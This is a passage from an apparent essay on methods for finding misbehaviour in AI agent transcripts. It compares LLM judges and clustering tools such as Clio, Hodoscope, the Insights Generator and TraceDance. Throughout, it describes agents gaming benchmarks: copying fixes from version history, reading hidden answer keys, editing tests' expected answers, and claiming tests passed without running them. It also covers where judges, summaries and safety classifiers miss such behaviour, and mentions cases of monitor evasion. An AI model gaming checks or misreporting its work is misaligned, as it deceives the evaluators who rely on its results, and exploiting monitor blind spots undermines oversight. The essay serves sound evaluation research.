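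*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that when researchers use language models to label text, even defensible choices of model and prompt can lead to wrong conclusions, and a dishonest researcher can pick whichever choice gives the desired answer. The paper recommends that researchers register their choices in advance and report the results from all of them. An evaluator could choose three wordings before the full reading and publish all three rates. With Haiku 5.5, the two extra readings of the invented corpus would cost about $106.

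### Does clustering start without a hypothesis?

Investigators don't name a behaviour before clustering, but they still decide which transcripts to include. For their pre-election Clio run, Tamkin and colleagues screened conversations by asking a model whether each one related to US politics, voting or the 2024 election, "even if only loosely".

That question is broad, but it still depends on an idea of what election abuse looks like. Suppose someone asked Claude for 500 invented Americans with names, jobs and hobbies, intending to use them as fake accounts during the campaign. If the conversation never mentioned politics, the model should answer no to the question, and Clio would never process the conversation.

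The instructions for summarising conversations also reflect Anthropic's worries. The model must assume neither good nor bad faith, but it must also be specific about potentially harmful conversations. One of the three sample summaries is about a refused request for help making anthrax. The summaries may therefore preserve more detail about familiar harms than about strange behaviour that nobody has classified as harmful.

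A run can produce thousands of clusters, so the analyst must choose which to open. Clio's concern rating, from 1 to 5, can guide that choice. The examples for the top two scores are self-harm, threats of violence and illegal activity, so an analyst who opens the highest-rated clusters first is looking for known harms. An agent that copied a fix without saying so would probably score 1.

Hodoscope's users have to choose which groups to compare. A user who expects models to differ may never group the runs by benchmark, and so could miss a loophole in one benchmark.

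Hodoscope's developers also had to decide which actions count as similar when they tuned the summary prompt. The prompt keeps file paths and other project-specific names out of the summaries, so it could hide misconduct that depends on which file an agent opened. If an agent read a hidden answer key, the summary might be "Read lines from a source file", the same summary that thousands of honest actions would get.

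The second line of each summary is the model's guess about the agent's motive. If that line reads "For understanding the code's history", a copied fix may end up beside innocent lookups. The researchers tried five methods for the map and chose t-SNE because its clusters were the easiest to interpret. This criterion is reasonable, but it favours patterns that already make sense to the people looking.

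### The same transcripts, grouped two ways

A small example shows how much the summary prompt can matter. Four agents fix two bugs, one in Django and one in SymPy. For each bug, one agent works out the fix and the other copies it from the version history. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, one for the task and one for the method:

| | Worked out the fix | Copied the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Django bug | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
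| SymPy bug | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |

The tasks are 3 apart because the summaries describe the project and the bug at length and the method only briefly. K-means minimises the sum of squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. With two clusters, grouping by task puts every point 0.5 from its centre, for a sum of 4 × 0.5² = 1. Grouping by method puts every point 1.5 from its centre, for a sum of 4 × 1.5² = 9. The software therefore groups by task, and each cluster contains one honest run and one copy.

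If the analyst then changes the prompt so that it asks what the agent did and leaves out project names, the gap between the tasks shrinks from 3 to 0.2. Grouping by task still gives a sum of 1, but grouping by method now gives 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, so the two copies form their own cluster.

### Is choosing a facet less restrictive than naming a behaviour?

A defender of clustering can reply that the analyst in this example never had to think of history copying. Clustering the answers to "What did the agent do to get its fix?" could also group agents that downloaded newer code or used a trick nobody has heard of. A narrow rubric for history copying would miss both behaviours.

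Hodoscope's results support this reply. Zhong and colleagues tuned their prompt only on honest actions from one collection of transcripts, but the map still grouped history lookups in two other collections. Their choices limited what the software could group but did not determine in advance what they would find.

Clustering has a smaller advantage over a broad search, because extracting a facet also requires a model to answer a question about every transcript, just as a judge does. The main difference is that the model describes the transcript when extracting a facet, whereas a judge applying a rubric usually gives a verdict. Docent's users can ask for descriptions too, and asking what the agent did can reveal more kinds of unexpected behaviour than asking what mistakes it made.

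### Stable categories can still be wrong

If the categories came mainly from an analyst's choices or a model's tendencies, one might expect them to change when those choices or tendencies change. Lu and colleagues tested this with AutoTraceGT on all 12 combinations of three datasets and four models. For each combination, they ran the software three times on separate sets of transcripts and compared the resulting codebooks using a similarity score with a maximum of 1.

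Codebooks from the same combination had a median similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.79 for codebooks from different combinations. Only 5% of the pairs from different combinations scored above 0.90, while the average within each of the 12 combinations was above 0.90. Different models also produced more similar categories on the same dataset than on different ones. The researchers shuffled the dataset labels 1,000 times to estimate chance agreement, and the real agreement was clearly higher for every dataset.

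Rewording the instructions made little difference either. With three versions of the open-coding prompt on the ALFWorld household tasks, the average similarity was 0.93, about the same as when only the order of the transcripts changed.

These results are good evidence that the categories depend on the transcripts. But the score compares the average embedding of each whole codebook, so it is weak evidence about any single category. In the test where the manager no longer favoured merging, the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20, yet its similarity to the original was 0.96. Two codebooks could have a very high similarity score even if only one had a category for history copying.

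Agreement between models also doesn't rule out a bias they share. If every model classifies a history lookup as routine, the codebooks will match and none will reveal the copying. The four main models all came from OpenAI's GPT family. Lu and colleagues also tried Gemini 3 Flash on the SWE-agent transcripts, and those runs ended with a median of 11 categories. They acknowledge that one further model on one dataset can't establish that the method is robust across model families.

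### Reading meaning into a cluster

People easily see a common theme in a group that doesn't have one, and clustering software makes this easier by naming the group. Clio's prompt requires a precise description and name for every cluster, so even a mixed cluster gets a plausible name. Tamkin and colleagues warn that names may be too broad, fit only some members or overemphasise one topic. The OmicsBench researchers had to examine the members of their clusters to notice that the failures in one were unrelated.

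An action can also seem to mean different things depending on which other actions it is viewed with. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a system that infers people's motives from records of their computer use. In one example, a user juggles administrative tasks, which suggests taking on too much when viewed with a record of volunteering for extra duties, but procrastination when viewed with a list of unfinished urgent work. Similarly, a history lookup looks like research when viewed with searches for function names, but like cheating when viewed with downloads of the official fix.

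Researchers who study topic models, which group documents by the words they contain, test whether a theme is real by adding an item that doesn't belong and asking people to spot it. An evaluator could take five summaries from a cluster, add one from elsewhere, and ask a reviewer who hasn't seen the cluster's name to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right one time in six, so if reviewers do little better than that, the name probably describes a theme the summaries don't share.

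### Safeguards

Neutral wording is the easiest safeguard. A prompt can ask how the agent obtained its fix before asking whether the method broke a rule. It should leave out the investigator's suspicions and other reviewers' opinions. Removing a hint is safer than telling the judge to ignore it. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, adding a one-line warning meant that the hint overturned 5% of correct verdicts instead of 18%, but also that it corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts instead of 30%. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a warning didn't reduce the total effect of earlier scores in the case they tested.

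Reviewers need protection from hints too. The two students who checked GPT-5's matching for AutoTraceGT saw only the two definitions in each pair, not GPT-5's decision or reasons. For the 244 flagged transcripts in the invented corpus, an evaluator could hide the names of the agents' models and mix in some unflagged transcripts, so that reviewers can't assume every case is suspicious. The judge would also have to cite a passage from each unflagged transcript, because otherwise reviewers could tell immediately which ones were flagged.

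Control transcripts show how often a method finds something that isn't there. An evaluator could apply the history-copying rubric to runs in which the later versions were unavailable, so any flag would be false. To test a comparison between models, they could randomly split one model's runs into two groups and ask the judge how the groups differ. If the judge describes a convincing difference, its account of how two different models differ deserves less trust.

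Hodoscope's users could do something similar by shuffling the group labels and redrawing the colours several times. If the shuffled maps have equally strong red regions, the original pattern may be due to chance. Each shuffle should give all the actions in a transcript the same label, because actions from the same run tend to resemble one another. Zhong and colleagues describe the density difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test.

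The last safeguard is to discover a pattern in one part of the data and test it in another. Suppose an evaluator compares two identical models on 100 behaviours, using a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time. They will find about five false differences. If they retest only those five on fresh transcripts, on average 0.25 will show a difference again.

Lu and colleagues separated their data in this way when they used AutoTraceGT's categories to predict failures. They built the codebook and trained the predictor on one set of transcripts, then tested it on another. The predictor used only the first half of each run. They measured how often it ranked a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. With GPT-5's codebook, it did so 81% of the time on web-browsing tasks, but only 60% of the time on customer-service tasks.

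For the invented corpus, the evaluator could put 5,000 transcripts in each half, explore the first, write the rubric, and only then open the second. Each half would contain about 25 history copies, so the split would make a rare behaviour harder to notice. All runs by the same user should go in the same half, because one person's unusual projects could otherwise create a pattern in the first half and confirm it in the second. A single user with unusual projects was behind almost half of Transluce's severe cases of monitor evasion.

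Splitting the transcripts and checking a finding on the fresh half can't correct a mistake that the judge makes in both halves. If the judge treats history copying as routine work, it will do the same in the fresh transcripts, and the agents will appear to have behaved well.

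## What happens when the two are combined?

An investigator doesn't have to choose between the two strategies. Most combined systems follow the same sequence: they propose candidate behaviours from a sample of transcripts, define each one, and then test every definition on the whole corpus. (Docent's example worked the other way round, searching for mistakes first and grouping the answers afterwards.)

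In the invented corpus, an evaluator could map the actions from 1,000 transcripts and notice a group of history lookups, which would suggest that the model might be copying the fix. The evaluator could then write a rubric for that behaviour and have a judge apply it to all 10,000 transcripts to count the cases.

### D5 and VibeCheck

The sequence is older than the tools for agent transcripts. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built D5, a system that explains how two collections of text differ. (The first author is Ruiqi Zhong, not the Ziqian Zhong who led the work on Hodoscope.) In their example, a user wants to compare the side effects of two drugs, and the collections are reports from patients who took each one.

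D5 shows GPT-3 a few reports from each collection along with the user's goal, and repeats this with different reports until it has 60 hypotheses, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia". A second model then checks each hypothesis against individual reports. The validity of a hypothesis $h$ is

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)],$$

where $T(h,x)$ is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that $h$ is true of text $x$. If 12% of the reports on drug A mentioned paranoia and 5% of those on drug B did, the validity would be 0.07. D5 keeps a hypothesis only if a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The system sees only half of each collection, and people check its findings on the other half.

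When the system was given the investigator's goal, 31% more of its hypotheses were relevant. The investigator's expectations therefore still shape the results, even though the investigator doesn't write the hypotheses.

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to pairs of language models. GPT-4o reads both models' answers to 20 prompts, five prompts at a time, and proposes ways they differ, such as formal versus friendly. Two judge models then score a separate set of answers on each difference. VibeCheck drops differences on which the judges rarely agree or that hardly separate the two models. It uses the rest to guess which model wrote which answer, and asks for new differences that might explain the wrong guesses. After three to five rounds, further differences hardly improved the guesses.

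Dunlap and colleagues showed that VibeCheck found eight of ten differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones that 200 annotators had helped to identify. One of the two it missed was that ChatGPT may make up facts, the closest thing on the list to misconduct. The researchers suspect that the GPT model proposing the differences missed this one because it has the same weakness.

VibeCheck's filter would also remove rare behaviour. For each prompt, a trait gets +1 or −1 depending on which model shows more of it, or 0 if they show it equally. The average over all prompts is the trait's separation score, and VibeCheck discards any trait that scores below 0.05. If one model copied its fix in 1% of tasks and the other never did, a perfect judge would give history copying a score of 0.01. D5's significance test would keep the same difference if each model had 5,000 transcripts, but GPT-3 would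 first have to propose it from the few examples in its prompt.

### How large a sample?

The first step can propose only behaviour that occurs in the sample or that the model can suggest from prior knowledge. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) derives its categories from a development sample and then applies them unchanged to the full set of responses. For a behaviour with a true rate of 2%, the paper gives an 87% chance that the sample contains at least one case, which implies a sample of about 100 responses. A sample of that size would have less than half that chance of containing a case of history copying from the invented corpus.

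In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 408 transcripts of everyday tasks, such as limiting a child's tablet use. Three of the researchers each spent more than 20 hours reading them, and three language models also reviewed them. Together they proposed 716 ways agents differed. A model and the researchers merged these into 23 rubrics, covering matters such as when an agent asks the user a question.

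They then tested the rubrics on 408 transcripts of new tasks. The labels alone were enough to tell two models apart 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Finally, a judge applied all 23 rubrics to 4,644 transcripts, three times each, producing about 320,000 labels.

If 0.5% of transcripts contained a history copy, a random sample of 408 would have an 87% chance of including at least one. But Song and colleagues wanted to describe general habits, so they removed any difference that didn't recur across tasks. This would have excluded a loophole specific to one benchmark.

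### Scouts and Investigators

The most thorough study of the sequence on agent transcripts comes from Scale AI. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system of language-model agents with three roles. It answers a broad question about a corpus, such as what recurring errors it contains, in these steps:

1. An Orchestrator sends out several Scouts. Each looks through a sample, typically 50 to 200 transcripts, and returns hypotheses with quotations and a rough estimate of how common each pattern is.
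2. The Orchestrator chooses the most promising hypotheses and gives each to an Investigator.
3. The Investigator has a small model extract the relevant feature from the transcripts, and writes Python code to count it and compare groups, such as failed and successful runs. It labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
4. The Orchestrator sends out more agents or writes a report on the confirmed findings.

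One finding was that agents answering questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam wrote Python code that ran without errors but solved the wrong mathematical problem. The report counted this in 94 of 112 failed runs that used Python. The researchers could confirm the total of 112 from the benchmark's records, but the count of 94 depends on a model's reading of the transcripts.

Scouts also look for things an agent failed to do, which an ordinary text search can't find. They imagine what an agent would have written if it had done the missing step, search for that text, and examine the transcripts that don't contain it.

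Manglik and colleagues say that Investigators test each hypothesis against every transcript, although the Investigators' instructions also allow "a large representative subset". Unlike D5, the system doesn't set aside fresh transcripts for testing. In a corpus of 250 transcripts, a Scout that samples 200 has already seen most of the evidence an Investigator will use to test the Scout's hypothesis.

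In the invented corpus, one Scout reading 100 transcripts would probably find no history copies, but eight Scouts reading separate samples of 100 would have a 98% chance of finding at least one between them. A Scout would still have to consider the lookup worth reporting. Its instructions help a little because they cover success patterns and differences in behaviour as well as failures.

### Which reports did the judges prefer?

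Manglik and colleagues gave several systems the same transcripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 compare their reports in pairs to judge which would be more useful to an engineer trying to fix the agent. Across Humanity's Last Exam and SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, the Insights Generator won 76.0% of its comparisons, counting a tie as half a win, and the next-best system won 60.7%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 79.9% and 64.3%, so the result doesn't depend on Claude judging reports written by Claude.

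The runner-up also combined discovery and measurement. It was Claude Code with the same division into scouting and investigating as the Insights Generator, but without the shared database that lets the Insights Generator's agents reuse each other's results. We can therefore learn little from the gap between them about whether combining the two steps is better than doing either alone.

A test within the Insights Generator comes closer to answering this. The win rate fell to 65.6% when Manglik and colleagues replaced the Scouts and Investigators with helpers that had no assigned role, and to 29.9% when the Orchestrator had to do everything itself. So dividing up the work made a larger difference than separating proposal from testing.

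The judges' preferences are also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Manglik and colleagues separately used a model to check each finding against some of the transcripts cited for it, then deleted the unsupported findings from four of the Insights Generator's reports. The judges preferred the original, less accurate report in 13 of 16 comparisons, apparently because it contained more findings.

### Did it find more?

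Manglik and colleagues measured coverage separately, because a preference for one report doesn't show that its system discovered more kinds of behaviour. The judge pooled every system's findings and sorted them into 50 distinct observations for each of the two benchmarks. A report covered an observation if it cited at least one of the transcripts cited for that observation.

| System | SpreadsheetBench | Humanity's Last Exam |
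|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator | 87% | 95% |
| Claude Code with helpers | 93% | 97% |
| Separate analysts whose findings are merged | 96% | 98% |

The Insights Generator had slightly lower coverage than the other two systems in the table, but it explained its findings better.

The list of observations came from the systems' own reports, so an exploit that every system overlooked wouldn't be on the list or lower any system's coverage. Coverage can also overstate what a system found, because a report can cite a transcript for one reason and get credit for a different observation about it. Planting known behaviours in the corpus would have tested recall more directly, but Manglik and colleagues didn't do this.

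### Did the reports help engineers?

In the main test of usefulness, twelve professional software engineers each had an hour and a half to improve a spreadsheet agent's scaffold (the prompts and code around its language model). Six received a report from the Insights Generator and six a report from the runner-up, without knowing which system had written it.

The original scaffold solved 27.0% of 100 new tasks. The engineers with the runner-up's report raised this to 43.2% on average, and those with the Insights Generator's report raised it to 57.4%. The 14.2-point difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016), but its size is uncertain because there were so few engineers (95% confidence interval about 4 to 25 points).

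Everyone in a group received the same report, so the experiment compared only one report from each system. No engineers worked without a report, so it is unclear how much of the 30.4 points came from reading a report. In a different test on the same benchmark, a coding agent that saw only the scaffold's code, with no report or transcripts, raised the success rate from about 42% to 78%.

The reports made little difference on APEX-Agents, a harder benchmark of long tasks in law, banking and consulting. Sixteen engineers took part. The original scaffold solved 19.4% of tasks, and the two groups reached 20.5% and 18.4%. The gap between the groups is three tasks out of 144 and could be due to chance (p = 0.053).

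Another twelve experts rated the individual findings in the two spreadsheet reports from 1 to 5. The Insights Generator averaged 4.25 and the runner-up 4.22. The Insights Generator scored higher for depth and the runner-up for correctness, but the experts disagreed too widely for either difference to mean much.

### Reports for a coding agent

Manglik and colleagues also gave the reports to a coding agent, which changed the scaffold, collected new transcripts and received a new report, for several rounds. The reports sometimes kept the agent from guessing badly about what to change. Without them, the agent added an instruction to the spreadsheet scaffold to enter a best estimate rather than leave a cell empty. Some cells should have been left empty, so the success rate fell from 80% to 58%.

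On APEX-Agents, the result depends on the choice of round. A developer would choose a round by its score on separate validation tasks, but Manglik and colleagues emphasise the round that scored best on the test tasks, which they acknowledge gives an upper bound. The original scaffold solved an average of 30.8 of the 144 test tasks.

| What the coding agent received | Tasks solved, round chosen by validation | Tasks solved, best round |
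|---|---|---|
| Insights Generator reports | 28 | 42 |
| Runner-up's reports | 23 | 32 |
| Transcripts without a report | 39 | 39 |
| Only the scaffold's code | 35 | 35 |

With the usual way of choosing a round, the scaffold built from the Insights Generator's reports did slightly worse than the original scaffold, and an agent that read the transcripts directly did best. The Insights Generator's best score was also the highest of seven rounds, while the others had two to four. Each result comes from a single trial, and validation scores predicted test scores only weakly, so the order could easily change.

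### Testing hypotheses is the expensive part

To see which components mattered, Manglik and colleagues removed them one at a time on APEX-Agents, with a limit of $50 per report. In the best round, the full system's reports led to 34 solved tasks. Removing the helpers, their separate roles or the Python environment reduced the number to between 30 and 32, which is within the normal variation between runs. Removing the tool that has a model extract a feature from each transcript reduced the number to 19.

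That tool does much the same job as a judge. Without it, 18.2% of the report's findings cited transcripts that didn't exist. The AI judges still rated this report's explanations and suggestions above those in the full system's report, because their scoring guide didn't penalise invented citations.

The researchers also varied the spending limit:

| Limit per report | Scouts | Investigators | Citations to real transcripts | Judged quality (0–3) | Tasks solved, best round |
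|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | 0 | 81.6% | 1.24 | 33 |
| $25 | 5 | 0 | 84.3% | 1.36 | 34 |
| $50 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 95.7% | 1.61 | 34 |
| None (about $174) | 8.3 | 12 | 99.8% | 1.87 | 42 |

With budgets of $10 and $25, the system ran out of money before it could send any Investigators, so the hypotheses in those reports were not tested on the wider corpus. Neither the Insights Generator nor the competing methods clearly improved on the original scaffold at any of the three spending limits.

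Using a cheaper model reduces the cost considerably. A report on APEX-Agents cost about $19 with GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights are public, and $174 with Claude Opus 4.6. Both AI judges preferred the GLM report. Testing twelve hypotheses on every transcript in the invented corpus would cost about $640 with Haiku 5.5 or $25,000 with Opus 5.5.

### Why the statistical baselines lost

Manglik and colleagues also built four simpler systems. One looked for commands, error messages and phrases that were more common in failed runs. Another calculated 40 to 60 hand-chosen features of each transcript, then ran significance tests, looked for groups with many failures, and clustered similar transcripts. The other two each used a single call to Claude to write a report, one from the statistics and one from 20 selected transcripts. The four systems won none of their 48 comparisons with the Insights Generator.

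This result doesn't test the kind of clustering that Clio and Hodoscope do. They cluster a model's summaries, whereas a fixed set of numerical features can leave out what makes a behaviour unusual. Without its summaries, Hodoscope did much worse on one of its three collections, so this difference could matter a great deal.

Clio and Hodoscope also rely on a person to interpret the patterns, but in this test no one examined the clusters and followed them up before the judge compared the finished reports. The first baseline would have been a poor way to find history copying in any case, because it looked for signs of failure, and agents that copy the fix usually pass.

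### Giving a judge examples from the map

A person can also add what they learn from clustering to a judge's prompt. Zhong and colleagues tried this with Hodoscope on ImpossibleBench. They spent less than ten minutes choosing six actions from the map, such as an edit to a test's expected answer, and added them to the prompt with comments explaining why most of them were suspicious.

The effect was measured in two ways. The first is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a judge gives a random cheating run a higher suspicion score than a random honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The second is recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is the share of cheating runs the judge catches when it wrongly flags 5% of honest runs.

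| Judge | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Caught without examples | Caught with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The examples improved the two weaker judges' AUC, but GPT-4o-mini still caught no cheating runs at the 5% threshold. The strongest judge missed three times as many cheating runs with the examples as without them, though its AUC fell by only 0.041. AUC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a large drop in detection at the low false-alarm rates an evaluator needs.

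Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have led the stronger judge to focus on those tricks, even though the prompt said the list was incomplete. They didn't vary the number or choice of examples, so a different set of six might have done less harm.

The experiment is also weak evidence about unfamiliar behaviour, because the original prompt already told the judges that changing a test was cheating. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on the history lookup after receiving information it had apparently lacked. When a judge misses a newly discovered behaviour, an evaluator could therefore add a description of that behaviour to the judge's prompt and compare recall on labelled transcripts before and after.

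### Using clusters to check a classifier

Clustering can also reveal where an existing search goes wrong. Anthropic runs safety classifiers, which automatically flag conversations for known types of harm. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was. For each Clio cluster, they then compared the average rating with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged.

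The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), but the clusters where they disagreed were more useful. Where the classifiers flagged many conversations but the ratings were low, the flags were probably false alarms. These clusters included the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters and advice on job applications, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details.

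Clusters with high ratings and few flags pointed to missed cases. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 31% of the conversations in a cluster of requests for unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A cluster like this is more useful to a developer than a list of unrelated errors, because it suggests what to change in the classifier.

Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's ratings as correct, so the audit shows where two automatic systems give different ratings. If both rate a harmful conversation as harmless, the cluster looks fine. Averages also hide isolated mistakes, since one missed case in a cluster of 100 would barely change either average.

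### TraceDance: from discovered behaviour to a benchmark

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods to build tests for new models from 252,557 real sessions with two agent systems, Claude Code and OpenClaw. They set aside 10,000 sessions from each system for discovering behaviours and excluded them when building the tests.

A small model read the reserved sessions and listed anything potentially undesirable, and a larger model grouped equivalent findings. People then selected recurring behaviours that left a recognisable trace in the logs. The final catalogue has 28 behaviours, including claiming that tests passed without running them. Clio-style clustering played a smaller part. The researchers used it to map the sessions' topics, not to find misbehaviour.

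In a discovery sample of 10,000 sessions, a behaviour that occurs in only 0.03% of sessions would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. But the researchers kept only recurring behaviours, so they would have left a behaviour seen only once out of the catalogue.

To find more examples in the remaining sessions, TraceDance first runs a program that looks for signs such as error messages or a particular order of events. A model then reads only the matches. In a test on three behaviours, this found an average of 57 confirmed sessions for 10 million tokens, compared with 37 for a keyword filter and 17 when the model read sessions directly. The program misses cases without those signs, and TraceDance stops once it has enough examples, so its counts don't measure prevalence.

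Min and colleagues searched for sessions in which an agent installed a software package, used it, and failed to add it to the project's list of required packages. The first version of the search accepted a session only if the agent edited the list later, so it excluded the worst cases, in which the agent never did. After a second model flagged the mistake, the number of matching sessions rose from 3 to 32.

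Two human annotators also checked 100 of the finished test cases, independently judging whether the original agent had shown the behaviour in question. Both saw it in 84 cases, neither saw it in 5, and they disagreed on the other 11.
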